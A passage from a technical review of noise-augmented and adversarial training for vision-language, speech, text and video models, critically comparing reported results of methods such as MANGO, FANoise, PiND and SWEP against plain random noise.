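MANGO also improved another network, LXMERT, which processes image regions and words separately before combining them. LXMERT improved on all six tests that Li and colleagues tried, by between 0.3 points on GQA and 6.2 on VQA-LOL Supplement. On four other tasks, such as finding the object that a phrase describes, MANGO improved base UNITER by 0.4 to 1.0 points.

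### The generator's effect and the effect of masking

The clearest evidence about the noise generator comes from experiments that added one component at a time to base UNITER. The plain Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 and was added to half of the training examples.

| Noise in training | Rephrasings | LOL Compose | LOL Supplement | IV-VQA (lower is better) | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
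| None | 64.56 | 54.54 | 50.00 | 8.47 | 47.29 |
| Images: Gaussian | 65.17 | 54.46 | 50.68 | 8.45 | 47.29 |
| Images: generator | 65.42 | 54.59 | 52.54 | 7.52 | 47.38 |
| Images: generator and masking | 65.51 | 56.67 | 55.20 | 7.39 | 47.51 |
| Words: Gaussian | 64.73 | 53.66 | 54.59 | 8.46 | 46.59 |
| Words: generator | 65.36 | 54.12 | 52.95 | 7.99 | 47.09 |
| Words: generator and masking | 65.63 | 55.79 | 56.54 | 7.53 | 47.45 |
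| Both: generators and masking | 65.80 | 56.22 | 56.49 | 7.32 | 47.52 |

The generator's clearest success is on IV-VQA, where learned noise on the images lowers the share of changed answers by 0.93 points and Gaussian noise has almost no effect. On VQA-LOL Compose, learned noise on the images scores only 0.13 points higher than Gaussian noise, and masking adds another 2.08 points. On VQA-LOL Supplement, learned noise on the words scores 1.64 points lower than Gaussian noise, contrary to the paper's claim that learned noise is better throughout.

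Li and colleagues attribute much of the gain from masking to question length, since the inserted tokens make short training questions longer. Length can't be the whole explanation, because masking image regions leaves the question unchanged and still helps on VQA-LOL Compose at least as much as inserting tokens does. Li and colleagues did not test masking without noise or with Gaussian noise, so the gain from masking might not require a generator.

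Even the rows without masking do not cleanly compare learned and random noise. In an embedding of 768 numbers, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 has an L2 norm of about 14, while the generator's noise has a norm of 1. The Gaussian baseline also lacks the divergence term and has only one noise level.

A second set of experiments shows that the divergence term makes a difference. It combines the two VQA-LOL tests into one score.

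| Version of MANGO, base UNITER | Rephrasings | VQA-LOL |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 65.80 | 56.61 |
| Without the divergence term | 65.01 | 54.55 |
| Without restarting the generators | 65.48 | 54.57 |
| Generators with a single linear layer | 65.54 | 53.14 |

Removing the divergence term lowers the VQA-Rephrasings score by 0.79 points. This drop is larger than the generator's lead over Gaussian noise on the same benchmark, which is 0.25 points for images and 0.63 for words. Training with Gaussian noise and the same divergence term might score as well as the generator.

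The last row is better evidence that learning the noise helps. With a single linear layer, the noise remains Gaussian, and the score on VQA-LOL drops by 3.5 points. The non-Gaussian shape therefore seems to matter, as it did for ANT on the full ImageNet-C benchmark. The table gives one result per version and no measure of variation between runs.

Li and colleagues also added masking to VILLA, which then scored 65.46 on VQA-Rephrasings and 55.96 on VQA-LOL. MANGO scored 65.91 and 56.55 on VILLA's pretrained network. So when both methods use masking, the generator beats projected gradient descent by about half a point on each benchmark.

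### Even noise in the vision encoder

Later methods for image-text models often return to random noise without an opponent. Choi and colleagues' method, Aether, mixes each patch embedding $x$ with Gaussian noise $\eta$ of variance 1:

$$\tilde x=\sqrt{a}\,x+\sqrt{1-a}\,\eta.$$

The number $a$ sets the strength of the noise. With $a=0.99$, the method multiplies the embedding by 0.995 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the numbers in the embedding have variance 1, this keeps their variance at 1. The method adds the noise in the vision encoder, after the information about patch positions, and leaves the text encoder unchanged.

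Choi and colleagues fine-tuned the image encoders of three image-text models on ImageNet labels. Accuracy rose from 83.05% to 84.37% for CLIP, from 86.22% to 87.01% for AIMv2 and from 73.64% to 73.79% for SigLIP 2. Standard augmentation alone brings CLIP to 84.10%, so embedding noise adds only 0.27 points of its 1.32-point gain.

The effect is larger for a base-size vision transformer without CLIP's pretraining, which reaches 81.17% with standard augmentation and 82.25% with Aether. Two earlier methods that blend the features of different images reach 81.32% and 81.28%. For a ResNet-50, Aether adds only 0.18 points.

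Choi and colleagues used retrieval on 5,000 COCO pictures to test how well a CLIP model connects images and text, which ImageNet labels don't test. The share of images for which the model ranked a correct caption first rose from 52.1% to 53.4%, and the share of captions for which it ranked the correct image first rose from 32.9% to 33.6%. This suggests that noise in the images doesn't damage their match with the text, at least at the strength they used.

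The main experiments do not include adversarially learned noise. They also do not compare the mixing formula with simply adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings. The difference may be small, because many transformers rescale the input to each block, which largely undoes the multiplication by $\sqrt a$.

### Noise that follows the strength of the features

*FANoise* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) adds deliberately uneven noise while training vision-language models to turn an image, a text or a mixture of both into one embedding for search. It uses contrastive training, as in CLIP, and adds the noise to the final embeddings just before the loss is computed.

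For each batch, the method puts the $n$-number embeddings into the rows of a matrix $X$ and computes its singular value decomposition, $X=U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions in the embedding space, and the singular value $\sigma_j$ measures how strongly the batch varies along direction $j$ (strictly, around zero). The noise along that direction is a Gaussian random number multiplied by

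$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n}\,\frac{\sqrt{\sigma_j}}{\text{mean of }\sqrt{\sigma}}.$$

They set $\alpha=0.1$. Suppose a batch has two directions, with singular values 9 and 1. Their square roots are 3 and 1, so the strong direction gets three times as much noise as the weak one.

The aim is to protect weak features. In tests with 1,000 embeddings of 1,536 numbers each, evenly spread noise made directions with singular values below about $0.8\alpha$ unrecognisable. Only about the first 600 directions remained recognisable at $\alpha=0.3$, and only about the first 180 at $\alpha=1$.

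In the linear model with squared loss, noise with covariance $C$ adds a penalty of $w^\top Cw$, and a feature of strength $\sigma_j$ needs a weight proportional to $1/\sigma_j$. With even noise, the penalty for using the weak direction in the example is 81 times the penalty for using the strong one. With FANoise, it is only 9 times as large. FANoise therefore encourages a network to keep faint features, whether they are useful details or camera traces, while a countermeasure against faint label-linked patterns needs to discourage them.

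Li and colleagues tested FANoise on MMEB, a collection of 36 datasets for classification, question answering, retrieval and locating objects. The score is the share of queries for which the model ranks a correct match first.

| Model | VLM2Vec, without noise (%) | FANoise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-V | 60.1 | 60.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 60.1 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 65.8 | 66.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6, low resolution | 55.0 | 59.2 |
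| LLaVA-1.6, high resolution | 62.9 | 66.4 |

The two largest gains are hard to interpret. For low-resolution LLaVA-1.6, the score for locating objects rises from 64.0% to 90.1%, while question answering drops from 50.3% to 43.1%. Such large and opposite changes suggest something else in the training also differed.

Evenly scaled Gaussian noise accounts for most of FANoise's gain on Qwen2-VL-2B. The score is 60.06% without noise, 60.93% with evenly scaled noise, and 61.08% with FANoise. Scaling the noise by $\sigma_j$ instead of its square root gives 60.69%. FANoise is 0.15 points better than evenly scaled noise, but the training used a single random seed.

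The noise also differs in strength. In the example with singular values 9 and 1, the formula gives the noise 25% more total variance than noise spread evenly over the same two directions. A comparison at equal variance would show whether the noise's shape matters. The paper includes no adversarially learned noise, although it mentions earlier work on adversarial examples in contrastive learning.

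Li and colleagues explain the benefit by deriving that noise gives mismatched pairs more weight. For an embedding $u$, however, the extra term in their gradient points along $u$ itself. The loss rescales every embedding to length 1, so moving $u$ along its own direction changes nothing. Expanding the loss to second order gives a different effect. If the candidate matches carry even noise with standard deviation $s$, the expected loss for one query is approximately

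$$L+\frac{s^2}{2\tau^2}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to candidate $i$, and $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature. This is a penalty on undecided matches. With $s=0.1/\sqrt{1536}\approx0.0026$ and their temperature of 0.02, it adds less than 0.01 to the loss.

In shorter training runs, plain noise on the final embeddings raised the average score from 46.99% to 48.73%, and noise on the input embeddings gave 48.46%. A penalty this small would not be expected to have much effect, so either small changes accumulate over training or some of the gain is chance.

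### A generator trained to help

In *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) train a noise generator to lower the loss. Their detector, PiND, has to separate photographs from generated pictures without relying on accidental differences such as JPEG compression.

An image encoder turns the picture into an embedding $f$, and a text encoder turns the label into an embedding $t$ of the sentence "A real photo." or "A fake photo." From $f$ and $t$, the generator computes a mean $\mu$ and a scale $r$ for each number in the noise:

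$$\delta=\mu(f,t)+r(f,t)\odot z,\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

One classifier, $h$, receives the clean embedding, and another, $h'$, receives the noisy one. All the trainable parts lower the same loss:

$$L(h(f),y)+\lambda\,L(h'(f+\delta),y).$$

After training, the detector uses only the image encoder and the clean classifier. It needs no generator and no label.

The encoder is Perception Encoder, a pretrained image-text model, and training adjusts only a small set of added weights. The training data are photographs from COCO and same-size reconstructions of them made with part of Stable Diffusion, so the two classes have the same subjects and dimensions. The table gives accuracy averaged over five test collections.

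| Noise in training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 88.3 |
| Random Gaussian | 90.3 |
| Random Gaussian, shifted to the average embedding | 90.7 |
| Generator that sees only the image, attention design | 92.3 |
| Generator that sees only the image, simple network | 92.8 |
| PiND, which sees the image and the label | 94.8 |

Unlike FANoise, PiND has a clear lead over plain noise. But almost half of its gain over no noise comes from one collection, Chameleon, where accuracy rises from 77.5% to 92.4%. The result also depends on the weight $\lambda$. Average accuracy is 94.8% at 0.2, 90.7% at 0.3 and 87.7% at 0.6, and the last figure is lower than the average without noise. Li and colleagues report these scores on the test collections and don't describe a separate validation set for choosing $\lambda$. They don't report a similar set of scores for different strengths of random noise, so PiND's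 lead over random noise is probably somewhat overstated.

With other encoders, the gain over training without noise ranges from 2.9 points for CLIP to 12.1 for a smaller Perception Encoder. None of the comparisons includes noise trained to raise the loss.

The explanation for PiND's accuracy is less convincing than the accuracy itself. Its generator is trained to produce noise that makes the label easier to predict, and the simplest such noise encodes the label. For example, the generator could add 10 to one number in the embedding for generated pictures and subtract 10 for photographs. The noisy classifier could then use that number alone and would hardly affect the encoder. The noise that Huang and colleagues planted similarly kept networks from learning the pictures. PiND has some protection because its clean classifier never receives the noise. The two generators that receive only the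 image also show that the benefit doesn't come only from access to the label.

Li and colleagues say that the noise suppresses features that hold only in the training data. They point out that, without noise, the training loss drops to about 0.2 within 100 steps, while with random noise it is still about 0.3. The slower drop is compatible with that claim, but a network may also learn useful features more slowly when its embeddings are noisy.

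A better test would change a known trace, as Grommelt and colleagues did with JPEG compression. On one test collection, PiND's accuracy is 97.4% on the original files, 95.2% after compression at quality 95 and 88.7% at quality 60. The other detectors in the comparison do much worse, but the paper doesn't report results on compressed images for the same detector trained without noise. Much of PiND's tolerance to compression could therefore come from the strong pretrained encoder or the matched training pictures.

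## Noise generators for speech, text and video

Training with noise assumes that the noise doesn't change an example's correct label. For photographs, limiting the size of the noise usually ensures this, but other kinds of data need different limits.

A sound recording is a list of numbers, often 16,000 per second, so a program can add noise to it as easily as to pixels. The noise's effect on a listener depends on its loudness relative to the speech. Text consists of separate words, so a program either changes whole words or, as in MANGO, adds noise to their embeddings. In video, noise can also be correlated over time. Noise drawn independently for each frame mostly averages out over a clip, as independent pixel noise does over an image, but background clutter that stays in view does not.

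### Pairing clean and noisy speech

For a speech recogniser, noise is any sound that isn't part of the words it has to transcribe, such as music, traffic, other voices or echoes. Developers usually mix such sounds into clean recordings and keep the transcript. Liang, Huang and Lipton (2018), in *Learning Noise-Invariant Representations for Robust Speech Recognition*, also required the network to respond to a noisy recording as it does to the clean one. For each clean recording $x$ they made a noisy copy $x'$ and minimised

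$$L(x)+L(x')+0.01\,\|h(x)-h(x')\|_2^2-0.01\,\frac{h(x)\cdot h(x')}{\|h(x)\|_2\,\|h(x')\|_2},$$

where $h$ is the output of the recogniser's encoder. The last term rewards outputs that point in the same direction. Without it, the network could reduce the squared distance just by shrinking all its outputs, and later layers could undo the shrinking with larger weights. A stronger version applies both penalties to every later layer as well.

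The noise came from MUSAN, a collection of 109 hours of music, speech and other sounds. On average, it was 12 decibels weaker than the speech, so the speech had 16 times its power. A difference of 6 decibels corresponds to 4 times the power. The table gives character error rates on LibriSpeech, a large set of read speech. In the third column, a discriminator is trained to detect from the encoder's output whether the recording was clean, and the encoder is trained to prevent this.

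| Character errors (%) | Ordinary training | Added noise | Added noise and discriminator | Paired at all later layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 6.5 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| Training noise, 6 decibels | 27.8 | 10.8 | 16.5 | 5.7 |
| Other voices, 6 decibels | 91.5 | 32.0 | 67.7 | 14.1 |
| Echo | 24.1 | 21.0 | 28.3 | 13.8 |
| Telephone quality | 14.2 | 12.2 | 21.3 | 6.4 |

Pairing roughly halved the errors left by training with plain added noise, whereas the discriminator made them worse under every kind of damage. This may be because a discriminator compares noisy and clean recordings as groups, while pairing compares each recording with its own copy. The encoder can defeat the discriminator by giving both groups the same range of outputs, even if a noisy "cat" ends up where a clean "cap" belongs. The variety of the noise may also matter. MUSAN covers many kinds of noise, and Serdyuk,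 Audhkhasi and colleagues (2016), in *Invariant Representations for Noisy Speech Recognition*, found that learning noise-invariant features beat ordinary noise training especially when training covered few kinds.

Pairing each recording with a noisy copy makes a recogniser tolerate the added sounds, but it doesn't remove noise linked to the labels. If the encoder is linear, with $h(x)=Ax$, and the noisy copy is $x+\delta$, the two outputs differ by $A\delta$. The recording cancels, along with any microphone hum present in both copies, so the recogniser can still use the hum if it predicts the words. Averaging the squared difference over the noise gives a penalty on large weights, much like the one from fixed random noise.

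In the 2018 workshop paper *Invariant representation learning for robust deep networks*, an overlapping team (Salazar, Liang and colleagues) repeated the experiment on the smaller Wall Street Journal speech set, with mixed results. They compared training on clean and noisy copies with and without the penalties. With other voices in the background, the penalties reduced character errors from 83.5% to 58.3%, but errors rose from 45.9% to 48.2% with echo and from 64.7% to 73.0% at telephone quality. On clean speech, the paired recogniser made slightly more errors than one trained ordinarily (12.3% against 11.2%), so the large improvement on LibriSpeech did not recur.

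*DASH* (2026) uses a newer form of pairing, in which a teacher network receives the clean copy and a student network receives the noisy one. Gradient descent changes only the student, so training cannot reduce the difference between their outputs by making the clean outputs worse.

### Second networks in speech recognition

Researchers often train a second network to work with a speech recogniser, usually to remove noise. In *Exploring Speech Enhancement with Generative Adversarial Networks for Robust Speech Recognition*, Donahue, Li and Prabhavalkar (2017) trained a generator to clean up noisy speech. This helped a recogniser trained only on clean speech, but training the recogniser on noisy speech helped more. Retraining a recogniser on both the noisy and the cleaned speech reduced word errors by 7% relative to training on noisy speech.

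*Boosting Noise Robustness of Acoustic Model via Deep Adversarial Training* (2018) trains a generator that cleans noisy speech together with a discriminator and the recogniser's acoustic model. On the noisy-speech benchmark CHiME-4, this reduced errors relative to the baseline by 11.5% on the test set and 23.4% on the development set.

Other work trains speech recognisers on adversarial noise without a generator. *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition* (2018) computes a perturbation for each recording with one gradient step. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning* (2022) places a denoiser in front of the recogniser and trains the two together under attack. One variant trains only the denoiser, because adversarial training can make a recogniser worse on ordinary speech.

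None of these systems trains a generator to make recognition harder, as ANT does for image classifiers. *Comparative Study on Noise-Augmented Training and its Effect on Adversarial Robustness* (2024) found that ordinary noise training made targeted attacks on most recognisers slightly less successful or more audible. The effect was smallest for wav2vec and transformer models.

### Adversarial noise that listeners cannot hear

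In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that four publicly available speech denoisers do not remove adversarial noise, even though they are trained on noisy recordings to remove noise.

They limited the perturbation by what people can hear instead of by its overall size. A loud sound masks quieter sounds close to it in time and pitch. A standard model of hearing turns this into a threshold $\theta_{t,f}$ for each short time window $t$ and frequency band $f$. Earlier studies had found that listeners could sometimes hear perturbations at this threshold, so Schwarzer and colleagues lowered it by 12 decibels. The power $P_{t,f}$ of the perturbation then had to satisfy

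$$P_{t,f}(\delta)\le\theta_{t,f}/16.$$

The attack uses projected gradient descent to lower a standard measure of how intelligible the denoiser's output is, reducing the perturbation wherever it exceeds the limit. In every setting, including nearly clean recordings, the denoisers' output was less intelligible than their input.

Fifteen audio researchers then listened to recordings from three of the denoisers. They could transcribe almost nothing from attacked recordings after denoising, while their word accuracy was at least 46 percentage points higher for attacked recordings before denoising. They distinguished attacked recordings from unattacked ones correctly 59% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The difference from guessing was not statistically significant, but it varied a lot between listeners and recordings, so some people could probably hear the noise in some recordings.

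The fourth denoiser, Full-SubNet+, resisted attacks more often, but only because its gradients grew to $10^{30}$ or more and disrupted the calculation. An attack that doesn't rely on these gradients might succeed more often.

These attacks require the denoiser's weights and the specific recording. Perturbations computed for one type of denoiser had little effect on another, and one perturbation shared by several recordings did only minor damage. A generator that doesn't receive the recording as input would therefore probably have to make audible noise to do much harm. Schwarzer and colleagues tried adding Gaussian noise to the attacked recordings as a defence, but it helped only somewhat, and only at levels that also made the denoisers worse on ordinary recordings. They did not test adversarial training.

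### Noise in word embeddings

In text, noise can mean typing errors, missing words or unfamiliar wording. Imitating this noise by replacing words is risky in question answering, where changing a name can change the answer. *Learning to Perturb Word Embeddings for Out-of-distribution QA* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2021) tested a method that corrupts a text and fills in the gaps with a language model. The method lowered the share of exactly right answers from 81.3% to 78.2% on SQuAD, a standard question-answering dataset, and from 45.3% to 40.0% on biomedical questions.

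Their own method, SWEP, leaves the words alone and multiplies their embeddings by noise. A generator uses the encoder's output for the question and passage to choose a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $r$ for every number in every embedding:

$$\tilde e=e\odot(\mu+r\odot z),\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

The generator and the question-answering model both lower the same loss,

$$\tfrac12L(\theta,e,y)+\tfrac12\Big(\mathbb{E}_z\big[L(\theta,\tilde e,y)\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\Big),$$

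where the divergence compares the learned noise with fixed Gaussian noise of mean 1 and variance $\alpha$. For a single number it is

$$\frac12\Big(\frac{r^2+(\mu-1)^2}{\alpha}-1-\log\frac{r^2}{\alpha}\Big).$$

This grows without limit as $r$ approaches zero, which prevents the generator from lowering the loss by switching the noise off.

Lee and colleagues reason that noise preserves a text's meaning if the right answer stays likely. But the noise could also keep the answer likely by marking it, just as PiND's noise could encode the label. SWEP's generator doesn't receive the answer, but it uses the same encoder outputs that the model uses to predict the answer. The model also trains on clean text, which limits how much it can rely on such marks.

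The table gives the share of exactly right answers for BERT, a pretrained language model, trained only on SQuAD.

| Exactly right answers (%) | SQuAD | Wikipedia | New York Times | Biomedical | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 81.32 | 76.42 | 77.54 | 45.34 | 63.94 | 60.74 |
| Adversarial perturbations | 81.39 | 77.29 | 77.67 | 45.47 | 64.55 | 61.38 |
| Fixed Gaussian noise | 81.77 | 77.95 | 77.92 | 46.40 | 65.50 | 61.57 |

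Fixed noise did better than adversarial perturbations on all six. The generator reached 82.24% on SQuAD, 0.47 points above fixed noise, so about half of its gain over training without noise came from learning the noise.

*Improving Lexical Embeddings for Robust Question Answering* (2022) tries to preserve meaning without a generator. It picks words at random and replaces each one's embedding with the average of the embeddings most similar to it. This keeps the change small, but similar embeddings do not guarantee similar meanings. "Hot" and "cold", for instance, can have similar embeddings because they appear in much the same contexts.

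### Language models

Salazar and colleagues also applied pairing to small language models, which predict the next word of a text. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word. A perplexity of 77.5 is equivalent to the uncertainty in a choice among 77.5 equally likely words.

| Perplexity (lower is better) | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 77.5 | 92.1 |
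| Blanks | 75.3 | 92.3 |
| Blanks, paired with clean text | 71.8 | 88.6 |
| Random words | 82.9 | 100.0 |
| Random words, paired with clean text | 74.4 | 93.7 |

Each earlier word had a 20% chance of being affected by the noise. Pairing helped with both kinds of noise, and blanks worked better than random words. This makes sense because a blank only removes information, while a random word adds false information.

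Recent work on language models mostly uses random noise. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) describes NEFTune, which adds uniform random noise to the input embeddings while a model learns to follow instructions. The paper's own method appends random embeddings to the prompt, which leaves the original words intact and needs no training. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) alters the words in 25% to 100% of the training instructions, for example by deleting some. It reports that this can make a model more tolerant of noisy instructions.

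*Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) adds random noise to selected layers. In one setting, a small Qwen model improved from 17.43% to 18.75% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The paper also calls a rise in a Llama model's mathematics score from 0.05 to 0.17 substantial, but if these are percentages, the gain is about one more right answer per thousand questions. Scores on some tests rose and fell across the noise strengths and choices of layer tried, so the best settings may have scored well partly by chance.

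*NoiseFormer* (Nyshadham and Polisetty, 2026) learns its noise, but does so to lower the loss. A transformer computes an attention score for every pair of words, normally from two different vectors for each word. Using one vector per word instead saves memory but can reduce accuracy. NoiseFormer adds Gaussian noise to the scores computed from single vectors and learns the noise's mean and variance.

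On five language tasks, average accuracy was 68.3% for the original design, 66.6% for the simplified one and 67.3% for the better version with noise. That version beat the simplified design on only two of the five tasks. The learned mean cannot have contributed, because the network converts the scores $a_j$ into weights $e^{a_j}/\sum_i e^{a_i}$, which stay the same when the same number is added to every score. Only the variance can matter. The model has about 117 million parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, and Nyshadham and Polisetty did not compare the learned variance with a fixed one or test the model on noisy text.

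### Noise that removes the action from a video

In video, noise can be a changing background, irrelevant movement or missing frames. *Representation Learning via Adversarially-Contrastive Optimal Transport* (Cherian and Aeron, 2020) uses a noise generator to identify the part of a video that shows the action. The generator learns to remove the useful content from the frames, and the method then describes the video by what distinguishes it from the altered frames.

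A pretrained network first turns every frame into a feature vector $x$. The generator takes the average vector of the clip, with a little random noise added, and produces a vector $n$. The altered frame is $\tilde x=\max(0,x-n)$. The objective is

$$\min_\phi\max_{h}\ \mathbb{E}[h(x)]-\mathbb{E}[h(\tilde x)]+0.1\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(x,y)-L(\tilde x,y)\big]+\mathbb{E}\|n\|_2^2.$$

Here $L$ is the loss of an already trained action classifier, and $h$ is another network whose output can change no faster than its input. The largest difference $h$ can produce between its average outputs for real and altered frames measures how far apart the two groups are. The generator reduces this distance so that altered frames still resemble real ones. It also raises the classifier's loss on them and keeps the noise small. On the training clips, the altered frames fooled the classifier about 60% of the time.

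The second stage looks for a few perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix $U$, that describe one clip of $T$ frames:

$$\max_U\ \min_\pi\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\|UU^\top x_i-\tilde x_j\|_2-\frac1T\sum_i\|UU^\top x_i-x_i\|_2^2-\frac{10}{T-1}\,R(U).$$

The weights $\pi_{ij}$ match original frames to altered ones at the smallest total distance, which is called optimal transport. The second term keeps the description close to the original frames. The third preserves their order by requiring the projected vectors to get longer over time:

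$$R(U)=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max\big(0,\ \|U^\top x_t\|_2^2+0.01-\|U^\top x_{t+1}\|_2^2\big).$$

If a frame has an action value of 1 and a background value of 2, and the generator removes the action, the altered frame has values 0 and 2. Keeping only the background gives a distance of 0 from the altered frame, while keeping only the action gives $\sqrt{1^2+2^2}\approx2.24$, so the first term favours the action. The second term opposes this because dropping the background also changes the frame.

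Cherian and Aeron tested this on JHMDB, which has 928 clips of 21 actions, and HMDB, which has about 6,700 clips of 51 actions. They used the VGG and I3D networks to produce the features.

| Accuracy (%) | JHMDB, VGG | JHMDB, I3D | HMDB, I3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the frames | 73.1 | 85.0 | 76.5 |
| Random noise | 77.9 | 79.4 | 72.5 |
| Learned noise | 75.0 | 90.0 | 76.4 |
| Learned noise, distortion and order terms | 79.8 | 91.5 | 79.4 |

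Learned noise scored 10.6 and 3.9 points higher than random noise with I3D features but 2.9 points lower with VGG features. The I3D comparison probably overstates the generator's advantage, because random noise did worse there than averaging the frames. The random noise had a standard deviation as large as the largest value in the feature vector, and the paper gives no results for weaker random noise. On HMDB, learned noise improved on averaging by more than 0.1 points only when the order term was included, and the table has no result for random noise with that term. After I3D was trained further on HMDB, the full method scored 81.8%, compared with 80.6% for I3D alone.

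This method separates useful content from the rest more directly than noise training does, but what counts as useful depends on the classifier. Noise linked to the label would therefore remain in the description of a clip. If the classifier uses the swimming pool to recognise diving, for example, the generator will remove the pool, but the description will still include it.

*VideoMoCo* (2021) is closer to ANT in how it trains a generator against a video encoder. The generator ranks a clip's frames by importance and drops the top 25%, and the encoder learns to produce a good embedding from the rest. The encoder first trains alone, because it was hard to train when it competed with the generator from the start.

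### Erased stretches in emotion recognition

Systems that recognise emotions from video, voice and words can have noise in any of these inputs. In *Noise-Resistant Multimodal Transformer for Emotion Recognition*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) create noise without a generator by setting a random stretch of the features to zero. The stretch covers up to half the sequence, in either all three sources or only one.

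The network's extractor is trained to produce features that make two discriminators fail. The first predicts which source a feature came from, and the second predicts whether a source contains an erased stretch. If no discriminator could detect the erasure, the extracted features would carry no information about it. However, a transformer then combines these features with unrestricted ones, so the complete model can still use the information the extractor removes.

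On MOSI, a set of clips rated from strongly negative to strongly positive, seven-class accuracy was 48.5% with this training and 46.9% without it. The difference is about 11 of the 686 test clips, which could easily be chance. On the larger MOSEI set, accuracy was 54.6% with it and 53.2% without. In both comparisons, the runs without it lacked both the erased stretches and the discriminators, so the results don't isolate the effect of the discriminators. In MANGO, masking contributed much of the gain on some tests, and Liang and colleagues found that a discriminator made recognition worse.

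Liu and colleagues also averaged accuracy over tests in which they erased between 0% and 100% of the input. Their model scored 31.3% on MOSI, compared with 27.0% for the best earlier method that they tested themselves. This test uses the same kind of damage as the training, so it doesn't measure tolerance of background sounds or poor lighting. The result depends mostly on the words. Erasing half of the text features lowered accuracy by 13 points, while erasing half of the sound or video features lowered it by about 1 point.

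### Gains over plain random noise

For speech and text, "plain random noise" in the table means training on randomly disturbed examples without pairing or a generator. For video, it means replacing the generator's noise with random noise.

| Data | Method | Source of the noise | Gain over plain random noise | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Liang and colleagues | Fixed, paired with clean speech | Character errors at 6 decibels fall from 10.8% to 5.7% | Partial, by an overlapping team with mixed results |
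| Speech | Generator trained to hinder a recogniser | Learned | No controlled comparison found | None found |
| Text, question answering | Lee and colleagues | Learned, to lower the loss | 0.47 points on SQuAD | None found |
| Text, next-word prediction | Salazar and colleagues | Fixed blanks, paired with clean text | Perplexity falls by 3.5 and 3.7 | None found |
| Text, transformer | Nyshadham and Polisetty | Learned, to lower the loss | No controlled comparison found | None found |
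| Video | Cherian and Aeron | Learned, to raise the loss | −2.9, +10.6 and +3.9 points | None found |
| Video, voice and words | Liu and colleagues | Fixed erasure, with discriminators | No controlled comparison found | None found |
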